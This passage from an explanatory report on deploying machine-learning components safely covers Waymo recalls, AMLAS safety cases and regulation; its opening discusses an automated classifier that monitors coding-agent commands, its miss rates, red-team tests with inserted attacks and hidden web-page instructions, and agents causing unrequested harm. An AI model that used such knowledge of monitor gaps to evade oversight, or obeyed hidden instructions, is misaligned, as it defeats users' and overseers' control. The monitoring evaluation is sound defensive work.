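The automated check, a learned classifier that examines each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The results can be divided further:

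| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. A person adds little as a second check here because people mostly catch commands that the classifier also catches.

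Whether the classifier is a good monitor depends on what share of safe commands it blocks, as well as on the 89% figure. Anthropic's article on the tester study doesn't report that share. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, reports a block in about 10% of its sessions, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

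Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test, Trajectory Labs hid instructions in web pages and other material, trying 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts hijacked any of the three Claude models protected by the check. By the 3/n rule, 720 independent tests would support a success rate below about 0.4%. But if the ten tries at a scenario always turn out alike, they count as only one test, and the results support only a rate below about 4%.

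Users behaved differently when the agent presented a whole plan, and rejected 39% of plans. Some rejections were probably matters of taste, so this isn't the rate at which users caught errors, but they were evidently reading the plans. Plans come up less often than commands, and they describe what the agent is trying to achieve, which users can judge without decoding shell script. An owner who wants confirmation to work should therefore have the agent ask rarely and state the consequences, as in "Delete 4,000 inspection records, with no backup?", so that an engineer can see a reason to object.

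Claude Code returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The user then reviews commands from a session in which something has already gone wrong, and the test results give little reason to expect careful review if requests again arrive by the dozen. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* follows a similar rule, letting the automated check handle all of his own coding but returning to step-by-step review when the agent's work affects other teams. This division is sensible if it keeps reviews few enough to be done carefully, and inserting test commands would show whether they are.

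### Handing a customer to a person

A company that uses a language model to answer customers can't rely on the model's expressed uncertainty to decide when a person should take over, because the model may guess fluently without expressing any. The subject of the conversation is often a better trigger. A gas supplier's assistant should immediately connect anyone who mentions a smell of gas to the emergency line, however confident its own answer would be. A simple search for words such as "gas" and "smell" is a useful addition to the model's judgment because it fails for different reasons, although it will miss a customer who writes "rotten eggs". Requests for refunds above a fixed amount can likewise go to a person.

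The assistant should also transfer customers to a person if they ask for one, or after two failed attempts at the same question. The employee who takes over needs the transcript and a note of anything the model has promised or done. Without these, they may issue a second refund or contradict the first answer. The employee also needs the authority to correct the problem, and enough colleagues on duty to cope when a billing fault sends thousands of customers to the assistant at once.

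## Recording the decision to accept, and revising it after release

Someone has to decide whether the test results and the operating methods are good enough, and others will later need to know the reasons for the decision. An assessor, such as a government inspector or an insurer's engineer, should be able to pick any row of the failure table and find how the component behaved, which operating method the owner chose, the evidence that the method works, the risk that remains, and who accepted that risk.

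At the pipe plant, the component failed the glare row because it never asked for a new picture. Suppose the plant adds a small program that rejects any picture with too many pure white pixels. With invented figures, the completed record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of input | Glare turns the rust white |
| Observed behaviour | Graded corroded pipes C in 32% of tests in medium glare and 77% in strong glare, often with high confidence |
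| Operating method | The white-pixel check rejects the picture, and the inspector retakes it at another time of day. After two rejections, someone goes to look at the pipe |
| Evidence | On 300 real photographs of different corroded pipes in low sun, the check rejected 291. The component graded 4 of the other 9 C |
| Cost | The check also rejects 2% of clear pictures, about 190 a month |
| Remaining risk | About 1.6 missed pipes a year, and fewer than 4 with 95% confidence |
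| Accepted by | Plant manager, 14 May 2026 |
| Valid for | Model version 3.2, the present cameras, up to 500 pictures in glare a month, and patrols at their present frequency |

The risk figure is based on an assumed 500 pictures in glare a month, 10 of them showing corroded pipes. The component would miss between 3 and 8 of those 10 without the check. The check lets 4 in 300 through, so about 0.13 of the 10 would get past it each month. The component can still misgrade a clear retaken picture, but the plant counts that risk in the row for ordinary pictures.

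The person who accepts the risk needs the authority to refuse it, and shouldn't be the developer, who has an interest in the release. The acceptance also has limits, so if the plant buys new cameras, the manager has to decide again.

### AMLAS and its log of erroneous behaviour

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The last stage, deployment, deals with what the system does when the component is wrong.

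In this stage, developers keep an "erroneous behaviour log". Before release, they use test results to predict what kinds of wrong output the component will produce, and list these in the log so that they can design a response to each. They also list faulty inputs, whether caused by noise, a complex environment or an attack. During operation, the system monitors the component's outputs and internal states, and the errors it detects go into the same log. A plant that has a failure table already has most of the log's first entries.

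The argument starts from the claim that the component still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the system. Developers support this claim partly with integration tests in realistic scenarios. They also have to show that the system tolerates the logged errors during operation. This takes evidence that they searched for errors thoroughly enough, that monitoring will detect any logged error that could break a safety requirement, and that the system will respond acceptably. For the glare row, the evidence would be the glare tests, the white-pixel check's results on real photographs, and a record showing that inspectors retook the pictures or visited the pipes. The invented record above lacks this last item, so an assessor should ask for it.

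An argument can have the right structure and still rest on weak evidence. In one of the guidance's examples, a car's pedestrian detector is unreliable on single frames, so the system uses the majority result from several frames. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so they will often share an error, and the majority will be wrong too. In another example, a car designed for daylight measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark. The system has many minutes to warn the driver at dusk, but almost no time when the car enters a tunnel.

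AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and the acceptable level of risk has to come from elsewhere. Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving that level from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from the views of experts and users. The first version of AMLAS also does not develop the claim that the behaviour observed in operation continues to meet the requirements, so owners need other guidance for the period after release.

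### An objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in a 2011 paper that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

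Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Defenders of the method also want independent reviewers to look for counterarguments. At the pipe plant, the assessor could try to photograph rust in low sun and get pictures that pass the white-pixel check and still get a C. This answers Leveson's objection only if the assessor has the time and access. Starting each record from an observed failure also helps, because the author has to admit a weakness before arguing that it is acceptable.

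### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers.

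The US standards institute NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it are expected to demonstrate that a system is safe, that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the pipe camera, this would include operating on a picture of a clamp that appears in none of the training pictures.

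For road vehicles, ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate the remaining risk before release and to keep watching for hazards afterwards. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI in vehicles and requires an assurance argument. The American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case for driverless vehicles. In aviation, EASA proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly to fit the AI Act. None of these texts gives an acceptable miss rate for a particular use, so the owner has to justify the chosen rate in the record.

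### Release in steps

The first step is a shadow deployment, in which the component runs without affecting any decision. At the pipe plant, the component would grade every photograph while engineers went on grading them as before, without seeing its grades. The plant could then compare the two sets of grades and send someone to inspect the pipes on which they differ.

Shadow running collects rare inputs slowly. With 10 corroded pipes a month photographed in glare, collecting 300 would take 30 months, so the plant had to take such pictures on purpose. Shadow running also doesn't show how people will treat the component's answers, since nobody acts on them yet.

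In limited use, the operator uses the component's answers but keeps the old safeguards. The plant might let the component sort the photographs from one unit and keep the patrols there as frequent as before. Hawkins and colleagues describe a hospital that tries out a retinal diagnosis system for six months, during which clinicians make every decision and can override the system. People readily accept a machine's wrong answers, so the hospital should also check that the clinicians override the system when they should.

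To widen use, the plant adds one unit at a time and waits for results before adding the next. It should set a standard for each step beforehand, such as a maximum number of misses found by patrols, and keep the staff and equipment it would need to go back a step.

### Figures to watch

After release, the plant can follow five figures. An override here means that a reviewer changes the component's grade.

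| Figure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm rate | Dirty lenses or new equipment | A broken monitor |
| Referral rate | Harder pictures | An overconfident new version |
| Overrides | More errors by the component | Fewer errors, or reviewers who have stopped looking |
| Time to respond | Too few staff | Practice, or hasty checks |
| Errors found later | More misses, or better patrols | Fewer misses, or fewer patrols |

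Most of these changes could have either a harmless cause or a dangerous one, so the figures can be a reason to investigate but are rarely enough to identify the cause. They also vary by chance. If a plant expects 1,250 referrals among 10,000 photographs in a month, the actual count will typically differ by about 33, so 1,270 is unremarkable but 1,400 needs an explanation.

Naveed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change that can make a component worse. In data drift, the inputs change, as when the plant repaints its pipes, and this tends to affect the alarm rate. In concept drift, the relationship between the input and the right answer changes. Suppose the plant adopts a coating that stays clean while the steel beneath it corrodes. Corroded pipes will look sound in photographs, so alarms, referrals and overrides may all stay level, and the plant can detect the problem only through errors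 found later. If it cuts its patrols because the other four figures look good, it loses its means of finding those errors.

### Changes that reopen the decision

Some changes should prompt a review of the decision even if the measured figures have not yet changed. A new model version may fail on pictures that the old one graded correctly, and Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A new site brings different equipment and lighting. More units make more simultaneous requests for help, and such requests overwhelmed Waymo's assistants during the San Francisco blackout. Staff cuts can make an operating method ineffective even when the component stays the same, because staff may no longer have time to read the cases referred to them.

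California requires approval for some of these changes. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) explains that a company needs approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before its driverless cars expand into new areas. The DMV approved new areas and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service, approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan in August 2026, after asking how the company protects riders during major disruptions.

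San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the blackout. Huneycutt's staff ruled that this was not valid grounds for a protest, because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars operate safely and wider policy belongs in a separate proceeding. The ruling may be legally correct, but it is a reason to record who accepts each risk, so that an objection reaches someone who can act on it.

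### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has revised its decisions repeatedly since 2025, and its reports to the regulator record many of the steps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a fault that appeared with its software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses, and the release changed how they predict what other road users will do. As a result, some cars that were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were flashing.

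Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its Safety Board decided on a formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, after considering, among other information, how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

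Waymo and the Austin school district judged the fix for illegal school bus passing by different standards. Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. An NHTSA official's email to Waymo records that the district had already documented 19 incidents and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). It is legitimate to set an acceptable risk by comparison with human drivers, but the law requires every driver to stop, and the district wanted the cars off the road at those times until they complied with the law.

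On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

The fix may have helped despite that majority. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and roughly nine months of school followed. If the fix had cut the monthly number of incidents by three quarters, there would still have been slightly more incidents in the nine months than in the two. The useful figure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix, sorted by cause. At least one later case had a different cause. A remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and the car drove on.

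### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo also revised its freeway driving several times in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June. For November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report the contents of a later recall notice.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
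|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix of cars passing ramp-closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June | Waymo's Safety Board reviews the incidents | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles, updates their software and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
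| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents | Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspends freeway service nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo has no final remedy yet | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

In June, Waymo said the errors occurred because the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second reason resembles the school-bus fault, in which a car prioritised getting out of a bus's way over staying still. Tests that present one hazard at a time could miss this kind of fault, so the failure table needs rows for cases where two sensible goals conflict.

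The November update shows how long it takes to confirm a fix. Eight incidents in 37 days is an average of one every 4.6 days. Even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of three days without an incident would have been about 50%. Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and longer if incidents come in clusters, as the three on 9 November did.

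The DMV's statement, which Rivers quotes, cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the agency also cited a car's encounter with police on Highway 280. A video showed the car trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other freeway markets, which Aguilar Prieto (2026) lists in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The wider pause was sensible because the year's first incidents had happened in Phoenix.

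Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), so it has gone back one stage in its release. It had used a narrower restriction in the spring, when it found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA's notice of that recall lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

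Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for cars that didn't respond properly to people directing traffic. The recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed this recall.

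### The crash statistics

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers reports alongside the two recalls. In *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Knutsson reports an earlier company figure of 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over 170.7 million miles, mainly on surface streets. Waymo also says there were no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents of October and November.

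The crash statistics and the recalls are compatible. Eleven incidents without a collision do not raise the crash count, no matter how close a car came to a road worker, and statistics gathered mainly on surface streets are weak evidence about freeways. The crash record supports continuing to run the cars on city streets, because it backs one of the arguments Adelard accepts for using a learned component, that the component removes bigger risks than it adds.

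It is a weaker argument for leaving the cars on freeways, because Waymo could remove the construction-zone risk by staying off them. But some passengers will then travel with human drivers instead, and if those drivers crash more often on freeways than Waymo's cars do, the suspension could lead to more injuries than it prevents. To judge when to return, Waymo and the DMV need crash rates for freeways alone, the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, and the number they entered.
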